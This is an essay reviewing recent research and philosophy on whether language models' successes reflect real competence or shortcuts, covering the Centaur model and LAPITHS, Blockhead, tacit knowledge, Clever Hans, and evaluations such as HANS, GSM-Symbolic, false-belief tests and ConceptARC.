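Centaur, a recent case, is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 trained further on more than ten million decisions that people made in 160 psychology experiments. It became very good at predicting people's choices, and its developers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call this an "ascription fallacy", the mistake of inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like performance. They find Centaur's performance unsurprising because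 it was trained to match people's choices. Their framework for checking such claims, LAPITHS, scores a model's design as well as its performance. They also use it to test whether systems that nobody would consider models of the mind can reproduce that performance.

They concentrated on an experiment called the two-step task. A player chooses one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On arrival, the player chooses one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly.

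Some strategies lead to different choices in this task. Suppose a rocket flies to the planet it rarely visits, and an alien there gives the player treasure. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will take the same rocket again, while one who plans will switch to the other rocket, because it usually flies to that planet. People do some of both. So outputs can be good evidence about a mechanism when the test includes cases where rival mechanisms produce different outputs. But the choices in this task still wouldn't distinguish a planner from a system with a fixed rule to switch rockets after an unusual flight that ends in a reward.

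Da Pelo and colleagues tested how well five ordinary language models predicted 300 human choices. Software copied the relevant part of a document about the game's rewards into the prompt. Each model's score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and giving each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores 0.693. The last column below converts each score into a typical probability.

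| System | Score | Typical probability of the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Five models with the reward document | 0.54 to 0.58 | 56% to 58% |
| A psychological model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Two of the five, without the current round's rewards | 0.669 and 0.688 | 50% to 51% |

The five models came close to Centaur without any training on the psychology experiments. Da Pelo and colleagues conclude that a good fit to human choices shows that a system can predict those choices, not that it shares a mechanism with people.

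The result in the last row weakens this demonstration. The document listed what each alien would give in the current round, which a human player can't know before choosing. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed that information, the two models they retested did hardly better than chance. Presumably the models had matched people partly because players learn which aliens are generous, and so tend to choose the ones that reward them. People certainly choose in a different way from the models. But because the models had information that the players lacked, the test doesn't show that a system with the same information as a person could match Centaur by simpler means.

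The comparison has other limits. Centaur's score came directly from its output probabilities, while Da Pelo and colleagues had to estimate the other models' scores from 150 repeated answers to each question, and they advise caution in comparing the two kinds of score. Two systems with the same average score may make quite different predictions about individual choices. All five of the other models were language models, one a later version of Llama. Nobody examined their activations, so they may share more of Centaur's inner workings than the argument suggests.

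Centaur's developers had also reported that its activations predicted people's brain scans better after the extra training. In reply, Da Pelo and colleagues asked three of the models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision. The models' patterns correlated with the real scans at 0.86 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the instructions included an example of a typical pattern. Some regions are consistently more active than others in this task, so a model could have scored well by repeating the example with small changes, as Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge. The result shows that this kind of correlation is not a severe test of whether a model resembles a brain, but it doesn't show much about Centaur's result, which came from a different method.

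For the design half of the framework, Da Pelo and colleagues listed four things that psychologists believe people do in the two-step task: learn a little from each reward, plan using the odds of each flight, keep earlier events in mind, and work within a limited memory. They weighted the four and credited Centaur only with keeping earlier events in mind, so it scored 0.17 out of 1 for structure. It scored 0.96 for matching human performance.

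Some of these judgments are straightforward, since Centaur's weights do not change during the game and its memory is far larger than a person's. The judgment about planning is less certain. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that Centaur's choices are consistent with planning, but give it no credit for planning because its design contains no explicit mechanism for combining the odds with the value of each planet. But a network can learn a procedure that nobody designed into it, so Centaur may still combine them. Researchers would have to test whether its activations encode the odds of each flight and whether changing those activations changes its choices.

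### The retreat to quasi-representations

Rowbottom and two colleagues argued in 2024 that a successful AI system probably represents its subject accurately. Many philosophers deny that a network can represent anything by itself. A map represents a city partly because people use it to, and Florian Boge has argued that, without a human interpreter, talk of representations inside a network is at best a metaphor. Rowbottom and colleagues replied that, on the leading scientific theories of the mind, brains represent things through causes, structure or function, and that networks could do the same. But in the abstract of a later talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, one of the three announced two doubts about whether the AI argument, as they had put it, was as plausible as the original.

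In *Explaining AI's successes*, Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) now defend the weaker conclusion that predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", which are things inside a system that would count as representations if they were about something. This avoids the dispute over what makes an internal state about anything. They also think anti-realists can accept the new argument, because one can understand quasi-representations in a very thin sense.

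Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel use the example of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. According to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026), GraphCast beat the leading operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 targets. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel consider how quasi-representations might explain that accuracy. Suppose that one group of activations rose and fell with the strength of a cyclone, and that later layers used it to predict the storm's position the next day. Those activations would do the job of a representation, and we could say so without deciding whether they were really about the cyclone.

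GraphCast's accuracy doesn't show that it contains the physics of the atmosphere. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that traditional weather forecasting feeds observations into differential equations and solves them on some of the world's fastest computers, while networks like GraphCast learn from past data. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) compares such networks to the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that predicted eclipses although its makers knew nothing of gravity. The comparison also helps to explain quasi-representation, since the device's gears turned in ratios that matched the cycles of the sun and moon. Its success was good evidence of that match but no evidence that it contained a law of gravitation.

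The weaker conclusion may be trivial, a worry that Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel try to answer. On a loose reading, almost any successful system has internal states that correlate with the right answers. Examples include the stored string "36 + 59 = 95" and a state that tracks the nearest noun when that noun is the subject. If these count as quasi-representations, the argument no longer distinguishes a task-relevant mechanism from memory or a shortcut. A stricter definition would exclude them, but the argument would then require a severe test, one that systems without quasi-representations would rarely pass, just as the earlier version did.

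How much this matters for interpretability depends on what researchers want to know. In 2024, Rowbottom and colleagues suggested that methods for explaining a scientific AI system should uncover the representations it actually uses. Those methods can still target a quasi-representation. Researchers can look for activations that vary with the strength of a cyclone, remove them and see whether the forecast gets worse, without any theory of what the activations are about. The argument gives them a reason to expect to find something, but they can't use it to predict where it will be or what it will track.

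When a model makes a mistake, it is harder to avoid asking what its internal states are about. Suppose a state inside a model tracks damage to vases, and the model uses it to pick out forgeries. The state might be a mistaken representation of forgery or an accurate representation of damage. To choose between these, we need an account of what the state is about. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, describes philosophers' long effort to find an account that would let us determine what a state is about from the physical facts. A researcher who only wants to predict the model's errors doesn't need such an account, because knowing that the state tracks damage is enough to expect that the model might call a chipped but genuine vase a forgery.

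Probes and activation patching can show that a network uses information about some feature of the world, but Kieval thinks they are "directed at the wrong target", because a scientist who uses a network to study the weather wants to understand the weather, not the network. Someone who asks whether a language model does addition or remembers the answers does want to understand the network, so this objection doesn't apply to that question.

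## Whether competence requires the right inner process

Suppose we know every step a model takes from question to answer, and we know that its answers are right in all the conditions we care about. Is it competent at the task? On one view it is, because competence depends only on what a system can do. On another view, some processes disqualify a system however well it performs, and the usual example is looking up stored answers.

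### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block defended the second view in 1981 with an imaginary machine. His target was the idea behind the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if people who exchange written messages with it can't tell it from a human. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, retells the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

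1. There are only finitely many sensible sentences with which to open a conversation.
2. Each opening has finitely many sensible replies, each of those has finitely many sensible replies, and so on until the conversation ends.
3. So a programmer could, in principle, store every sensible conversation up to some fixed length.
4. A machine that looked up the conversation so far and printed the next stored line would always reply sensibly.
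5. That machine would not be intelligent.
6. So the ability to converse sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Philosophers have nicknamed the machine Blockhead. The claim that it isn't intelligent rests on the intuition that whoever filled the table did all the thinking, since the machine only finds its place in the table and prints what comes next.

Nobody could build the table, because it needs a separate reply for every sequence of things a person might say. If the person has only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of n turns needs about 1,000^n replies. By the twenty-seventh turn that is 10^81, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80).

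Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence were the ability to converse sensibly, nothing could have that ability and lack intelligence, so a single possible exception refutes the claim even if nobody can build it. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the more cautious claim that if people can actually build a machine that converses this well, that machine is intelligent.

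The size limit applies to real models too. A model with a trillion weights would run out of room at about the fourth turn, even if each weight could hold a complete reply. A model that stays sensible for much longer must be using the same parts for many different conversations, though those parts might still be stock phrases and shallow rules. The limit matters little for narrow tasks. A table of all 8,100 sums of two-digit numbers is tiny, and even the 81 million sums of four-digit numbers might fit in the largest models. The size limit also does not rule out a model that has memorised a benchmark of 500 questions and works like a very small Blockhead on it, because a table only has to cover the questions that somebody asks.

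### The case for judging by behaviour

Philosophers who put behaviour first define competence in two main ways. On a dispositional view, a competent system is disposed to succeed over a range of conditions, as Ryle's marksman is. Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett defended, starts from the person judging the system. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that we are justified in attributing beliefs to a system if doing so has predictive power. For example, you can predict that a chess program will move its threatened queen by assuming that it wants to win and sees the danger, which is much easier than tracing its code. The paper notes that on such an undemanding view, even chess computers and simple chatbots might count as having beliefs.

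One reason to judge by behaviour is that we already judge people that way. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined a pen-pal we had exchanged letters with for a lifetime. We would conclude that the pen-pal had a mind without needing to see them, and Harnad thought it would be arbitrary to drop that conclusion if we learned that a machine had written the letters.

It is also not enough for a sceptic to say that a model only multiplies matrices. We explain what people do by their beliefs and also by their neurons. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the sceptic has to say why a mechanical explanation would rule out a psychological one in a language model if it doesn't in a person.

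Blockhead is harder for these views, because it has all the right dispositions and we could predict its behavior perfectly well by treating it as an intelligent speaker. A defender could reply that it stops answering once a conversation runs past the end of its table, but Block could make the table cover conversations longer than any human life. The remaining options are to accept that Blockhead is competent, strange as that sounds, or to say that ordinary concepts were never meant for machines larger than the universe.

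Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, criticise a common way of deciding whether a model has beliefs. Researchers list the features of belief, look for an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. On one such list, beliefs should usually be true, be consistent with each other, occur across many subjects and guide behaviour. Researchers often look for such a state by training a probe to separate true statements from false ones.

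Friedman and Duede call these methods "too fragile" to support the conclusions people want to draw from them. One early probe for truth failed on negated statements, though later work has overcome many such problems. A probe might also be detecting something that only correlates with truth in its training examples, such as whether experts widely believe a statement.

The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. The philosopher Michael Bratman used "acceptance" for treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, but privately doubt it. Suppose a user asks a model to design a boiler on the assumption that a certain alloy withstands 600 degrees, and researchers find activations that mark this claim as true. Suppose also that these activations fit with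 others that mark related claims, and that they shape the design. Both a belief and an acceptance would do all this.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance in people by looking at what changes the attitude. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. A tester could therefore ask about the alloy in an unrelated conversation, then raise the stakes of a mistake and change the evidence, one at a time. Friedman and Duede think that present probes are too coarse to draw this distinction, and that even designing suitable training examples for a finer probe would itself be a research project.

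They want researchers to start with severe tests of behaviour in varied contexts, then examine the model's internals using hypotheses drawn from those tests. Neuroscience has a precedent. Some fish sense their surroundings with weak electric fields, and researchers had studied them by applying signals to the whole body. The researchers had to watch the fish hunt to learn that such broad signals come mainly from other fish, and that prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

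A language model's context includes its training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and the earlier conversation. In an experiment that Friedman and Duede describe, researchers asked models for their opinion on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. The models then debated the subject or read about it. When the researchers asked again, both the stated opinions and the choices had shifted. The researchers could show this, which is useful to know before relying on a model in a long conversation, without settling whether the opinions were beliefs.

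The belief example strongly supports varying the context, but it is a weaker argument against looking inside the model, since researchers could record activations while they vary the stakes and the evidence. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods are worth pursuing and deny only that they provide most of the explanation. They also largely set aside whether models have mental states. Their argument is about how to investigate models, so it doesn't answer Block's argument, because Blockhead would pass every conversational test they could devise.

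### The case for looking at the process

Grzankowski criticises a 2023 study in which Sébastien Bubeck and his colleagues gave GPT-4 a long series of tasks, many inspired by psychology, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He objects that such tests work for children and crows because we already know a lot about them. Evolution and the study of brains give us reason to think that a child who passes a test does so in something like the way an adult does. We have no such background for a language model, which has a different physical make-up and was trained on much of the internet, so a test that is good enough for children may not be good enough for models.

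Grzankowski also thinks that a mimic could pass, even a flexible one. Asking for something new might expose real mimics that are inflexible, as Blockhead is, but he argues that flexibility isn't enough for competence. He uses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very clever octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and starts to send its own replies. The octopus has no script, but it doesn't seem to know English either. He thinks it falls short because it doesn't handle the signals on the basis of what they mean.

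That condition sounds mysterious, so he borrows an account of it from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs whenever fruit hangs overhead. When the state causes the animal to reach up, it gets fed, and the reward strengthens the link between the state and reaching. The state now causes reaching because it indicates fruit, and for Dretske this makes it represent fruit. A thermostat's metal strip indicates temperature, but only because an engineer put it there for that purpose. Training could play the same role for a model as reward does for the animal.

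Grzankowski proposes, without fully defining intelligence, that we say which processes would amount to competence at a task and then check whether the model has one. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence such as "John and Mary went shopping, then John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Researchers who traced the circuit behind this found that it carries out something like this procedure: find the names, drop any that occur twice, and print the one that is left. A competent speaker would use the facts that John is doing the giving and that people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski concludes that the researchers found "a dumb process", and that the output alone would not have revealed this.

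But the example doesn't show that the process matters apart from behaviour, because the procedure and the speaker would give different answers for other sentences. In "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so the shopkeeper gave a bottle of milk to", the procedure still gives "Mary", and a speaker would say "John". So someone who cares only about behaviour can also deny that the procedure is competent. The two views disagree only in a case like Blockhead, where the behaviour is right everywhere.

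Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, adapts a more precise condition from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule as a statement and consults it. It merely conforms to the rule if only its outputs match. Tacit knowledge lies between the two, where the rule isn't stored as a statement but describes a structure inside the system that causes the outputs.

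The central requirement is that related answers share a cause. A network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin" has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if one internal structure produces the answer however the question is worded. A network that has memorised each sentence separately may behave identically but has no such structure. Researchers can tell the two apart by intervening on them. Changing the shared structure changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorised sentence affects only that sentence. Blockhead, which has a separate entry for every conversation, is the most extreme example of a system that fails this requirement.

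Budding finds preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge in an experiment from 2022. Researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change mostly carried over to rewordings of the question and mostly left the model's answers about unrelated facts unchanged. But a later study found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so the 2022 researchers may not have located the structure that normally produces the answer. Budding also leaves open whether "knowledge" is the right word for what the model has.

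Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, replace the question of whether a model understands with three tiers of understanding. They assume that understanding means grasping connections. Each tier concerns a different kind of connection, so each needs different evidence from inside the model.

| Tier | What the model does | Evidence from inside |
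|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Forms "features" that connect diverse manifestations of a single entity or property | A feature that responds to the thing in its many forms, responds most strongly only to that thing, and alters the output when researchers alter it |
| State-of-the-world understanding | Learns contingent factual connections between features, and tracks changes in the world | Links between features that supply facts, and an internal record that updates with events and guides the output |
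| Principled understanding | Stops relying on memorised facts and discovers a compact circuit that connects them | A circuit that produces the right outputs for a whole class of inputs, including new ones |

A feature here is a direction in the space of a layer's possible activations, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly it represents the feature's concept. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge.

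The evidence for the second tier includes Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the activations that seemed to record the board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Grzankowski regards this model as a real spark of intelligence, if the findings hold up.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a small network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. It first memorised the sums it was trained on. After about 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer new sums almost perfectly by treating each number as a rotation around a circle and adding the rotations. Hardly anyone adds this way, so the right inner process need not be the one people use.

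Beckmann and Queloz allow that a model with such mechanisms may not always use them. In the last few moves of a game, Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its record of the board, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then. They think we should ask which mechanisms handle a given task, rather than whether the model as a whole understands. They also warn against generalising from Othello, a closed game with 64 squares, to the open-ended world.

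### A model with many narrow rules

The two sides are easiest to compare on a case between a table and a general method. Imagine a model that adds two-digit numbers with 424 narrow rules, a tidier version of what experiments suggest some real models do:

- 100 rules give the last digit. One says that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.
- 324 rules give a range. They divide the numbers from 10 to 99 into 18 blocks of five, with one rule for each pair of blocks. One says that a number from 35 to 39 plus a number from 55 to 59 gives a sum from 90 to 98.

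Each range contains nine numbers that all end in different digits, so one rule of each kind always picks out a single answer, such as 95 for 36 + 59. The model gets all 8,100 sums right.

On a dispositional view, a language model that reliably adds two-digit numbers but fails on longer ones is competent at the first task and incompetent at the second. Dennett could say much the same, because treating the model as an adder predicts its answers up to 99 + 99 but not for longer numbers. Friedman and Duede would also want to vary the wording and the surrounding conversation, and warn against assuming that success in one context carries over to another.

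Applying Budding's condition gives a more detailed result. If we change the rule for 6 and 9, all 81 sums with those endings go wrong, so the model's answers to them share a cause. If we change one range rule, at most 25 sums go wrong. No single change affects all the sums, but one would if the model used the same procedure to work through the columns of every sum. The model therefore seems to have tacit knowledge of many small rules, but not of addition.

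On Grzankowski's approach, the rules might amount to competence at adding, depending on which processes we count as adding. They respond to the sizes and last digits of the numbers, and training may have kept them for that reason, which would meet Dretske's condition. Beckmann and Queloz would presumably deny the model principled understanding, since it has no compact circuit for addition. But they don't say how large a circuit can be and still count as compact, and 424 rules are far fewer than 8,100 stored answers.

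Column addition uses narrow rules too. Someone who adds on paper relies on a hundred memorised sums of single digits, but they use the same hundred in every column, so three-digit sums need no new ones. The imaginary model would need 32,400 range rules for three-digit sums. So rules and a general method differ partly in degree, and the difference shows in how fast the number of rules grows as the numbers get longer.

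### Disagreements about facts and about the word

Much of the dispute is about facts. One is whether the model can add longer numbers, and both sides would accept the result of a test. Another is whether changing one part of a model affects a single answer or a whole family of answers. Friedman and Duede doubt that present methods can identify a belief, while Beckmann and Queloz think interventions have already identified something like concepts and principles. These claims are compatible, since a belief needs more than a concept does, but better experiments could help where the two views do conflict.

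No further experiment would settle whether the model is competent at two-digit sums, because the 424 rules and the 8,100 right answers are already known. People who disagree about whether to call it competent are using the word differently. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, and a very fine-grained theory might make this discomfort part of what belief is, which would exclude any system without it. A coarser theory would ignore it. We have to choose how finely to define a capacity, and more data about the model wouldn't settle that choice.

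The choice of whether competence requires the right inner process isn't arbitrary, because people use the word for different purposes. A shop that only ever adds two-digit prices loses nothing by calling the model competent. The process matters more in a case Grzankowski describes, where two models for approving mortgages reject every Hispanic applicant. One tracks a bizarre and financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide with being Hispanic, and the other represents ethnicity and uses it. Both are useless to the bank, but he thinks the second is morally worse, even though the decisions are the same.

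The broader use of "competence" seems better for judging success at a task. If competence is the underlying capacity to do the task, then the 424-rule model has it for two-digit sums, and Blockhead would have it for conversations that fit in its table. Calling them competent doesn't imply that they understand anything. Understanding may well require a particular kind of process. But if we call them competent, we do have to say where the capacity ends, and for that we often need to know the process. Someone who had seen only the 8,100 right answers couldn't know that the 424-rule model fails at 100 + 100.

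## What changed inputs reveal about how a model succeeds

The sum 100 + 100 is a useful test because column addition and the 424 narrow rules give different results on it. Whenever two mechanisms could explain a model's success, a tester can look for inputs on which they would give different answers and see which answer the model gives.

The best inputs for detecting a shortcut are those on which it would produce one particular wrong answer. For example, a model that keeps completing phrases like "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" makes the error it would make if it matched the verb to the nearest noun. A wrong answer to a long sum is little evidence of the model's method, because it could have many causes.

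### The horse Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, a German horse named Hans seemed to read, add and tell the date, answering with taps of his hoof. His owner, Mr von Osten, believed that Hans worked out the answers himself, but Hans could instead have been getting them from somebody nearby. Both explanations predict a right answer when the questioner knows it, and they make different predictions only when nobody nearby does.

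In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes how he created such cases. To test reading, he showed Hans numeral cards that no person present could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum.

| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
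| Read a numeral | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Find a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or confused horse would have done badly in both. In one series, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 when von Osten didn't know the number on the card, then tapped 8 once von Osten knew it.

Hans evidently depended on the questioner, but these trials didn't show how. Von Osten thought the horse could hear a question asked only in the mind, and his experiments with earmuffs and placards seemed to support this. When Pfungst repeated them, Hans gave some right answers with his hearing supposedly blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst didn't ask the question, even silently.

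Pfungst then used large blinders to test whether Hans relied on sight. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he couldn't. He wore the blinders in all these trials, so discomfort can't explain the difference.

An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had been much less clear. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had seen over the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as ones in which the horse couldn't see. This raises the success rate without sight from 24% to about 53%, which makes Hans look far less dependent on his eyes than he was. Someone testing a language model can make the same mistake by rewording a question but leaving the telltale cue in place.

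The cue was a tiny movement. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. These tests are better evidence than Hans's failures, because a confused horse would also fail but wouldn't keep stopping at whatever number Pfungst chose.

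The trials with large blinders help show whether Hans could count a little but trusted people more than himself. In those trials, he had no movement to follow and could still earn a treat with a right answer. He got two right out of 35, although he spent much of the time straining to see the questioner. The trials in which the questioner didn't know the answer are less relevant, because the questioner presumably still moved at some point, and Hans may have followed that movement instead of his own count.

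### Shortcuts in language and arithmetic

In 2019, Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen applied this design to language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on many such questions by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "The pilot was praised by the cook" and "The pilot praised the cook". McCoy and his colleagues built a test called HANS from pairs on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer. On HANS, models that had scored well on an ordinary test mostly answered yes, as they would if they were using the shortcut. Those models were tiny by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but researchers still use the design.

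GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024, turned school mathematics problems from GSM8K into templates to vary the names and numbers. Suppose the original problem asks how many pens Mia has if she buys 12 on Monday and 7 on Tuesday. A model that had memorised the problem might still answer 19 after the 7 became an 8. Scores tended to fall when the numbers changed, and they fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that three of the pens are blue. A model that answers 16 to the original problem with this remark added has probably subtracted the 3 by following a rule like "use every number in the question".

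Reworded questions have also exposed shortcuts in tests of whether models understand what other people believe. In a classic test from child psychology, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and then a second character moves it. A child who says the first character will look in the original place seems to understand that people can have false beliefs. Language models often pass this test, but a model could pass by always naming the original place.

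Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used 192 questions that can expose such rules, made from twelve stories with sixteen versions each. In half the versions, the first character is away when the object moves, and in the other half she watches. The last line describes either what she "thinks", as in "she thinks the book is in the", or an action, as in "she goes to get the book from the". The versions also vary the order in which they mention the two places, so always picking the last one mentioned doesn't work.

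Suppose the book moves from a box to a shelf. Four possible rules give these answers:

| Rule | Away, "thinks" | Away, "goes to get" | Watching, "thinks" | Watching, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow what she saw (correct) | box | box | shelf | shelf |
| Name the old place | box | box | box | box |
| Name the real place | shelf | shelf | shelf | shelf |
| Treat "thinks" as a sign that she is wrong | box | shelf | box | shelf |

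The 17 models that Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested tended to answer as the last rule predicts. The word "thinks" made them more accurate when the character had been away and less accurate when she had watched. Larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief stories. Many tests use only false-belief stories, and such a test would have shown the improvement but not the decline.

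This association is useful for a model to learn, because people tend to say "Alex thinks Bo went to the store" when Alex may be wrong, and "Alex knows" when he isn't. Other researchers have found that the word sways people in a similar way. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore suggest that the association sometimes helps and sometimes hinders any reasoning the models do about beliefs. They don't conclude that the models can't do such reasoning. They also searched the training text of two of the model families and didn't find the stories there, which makes memory an unlikely explanation for those models' right answers.

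### Right answers from unintended rules

Testers can also ask a model what rule it used. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles based on the first ARC test. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside", and their designers meant them to be easy for people.

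*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported that GPT-4 solved 25% of the abstract reasoning tasks. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 76% when it received the grids as arrays of digits and could run Python code. People solved 73% on their first attempt, but the earlier paper reported 91% for people, so whether o3 had overtaken them depends on which figure one uses.

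Beger and colleagues asked each model to write down its rule along with its answer, then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule "correct-intended" if it used the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, and "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way. A rule that didn't fit the examples counted as incorrect.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least frequent values, sorted them and took the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of the digits that happened to represent the colours. In another puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two. Its rule fitted all the examples but failed on the new grid.

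For the puzzles that each solver got right, the rules broke down as follows:

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people, the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding rules that nobody could classify. So accuracy overstated how often o3 had grasped the intended idea. But nearly three-quarters of its right answers came with the intended rule, so it would be wrong to say that o3 succeeded mainly through shortcuts.

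The rule a model writes down may not be the one that produced its answer. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing rules with grids, and found that the two matched in over 90% of the cases they examined, including cases where the grid was wrong. This makes the rules useful evidence, although a model could have found the grid some other way and then described it accurately.

The comparison with people is also uneven because people saw coloured pictures, while the models received digits standing for the colours. Only the models could have used a rule based on the size of those digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might use some of the same shortcuts, but point out that high scores on this format had led others to credit models with humanlike abstraction.

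The rules also varied from run to run. When Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 of the puzzles three times, it produced the same class of rule all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. A model may therefore solve the same puzzle with the intended idea on one run and with a coincidence about digits on the next.

Changing the input would test these rules more directly. Suppose the middle-colour puzzle used a strip of three cells with colours numbered 2, 5 and 8, in that order. The intended rule and Claude's rule both give 5. If we rearrange the strip as 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

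Beger and colleagues tried a cruder change on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They took the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the first two ARC tests, and replaced only the digits, which are just labels, with symbols such as "?" and "&". On ARC-AGI-1, the model's scores in two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, they fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%.

Beger and colleagues, who call the experiment preliminary, take this as a sign that models have overfitted to the digits, or adapted too closely to the format in which such puzzles usually appear. The drop might also have happened because rows of punctuation are harder for a model to read and copy. Swapping the digits among themselves, so that 3 stood for the colour that used to be 7, would help to separate these explanations, because it would disturb memorised puzzles and some number patterns but keep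 the familiar format. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its score even with the symbols, so most of its success there didn't depend on digits.

### Puzzles that no model has seen

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so a recent model may have seen its puzzles in training. New puzzles can rule this out, but changing only the picture tests just whether the model remembers the old one. Testing whether it can work out a rule requires a new rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates both new pictures and new rules. It combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action, such as recolouring whatever lies inside a rectangle. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles for the same 16 concepts and checked every one by hand.

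Eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, averaged 54% on the old puzzles and 31% on the new ones. Memorising some of the old puzzles could explain the gap, but the new ones may also be harder. For example, the answer to an old counting puzzle is usually a separate bar, while the new ones require drawing coloured stripes over the original grid. The models also ranked similarly on both sets. To show that memory caused the gap, researchers would need old and new puzzles of equal difficulty, perhaps matched by how well people do on them.

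The new set is better suited to testing whether a model that solves a puzzle has found its rule. Each new puzzle has ten test grids instead of the usual three. A partial rule may work on some of them by coincidence, but it is less likely to work on all ten. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

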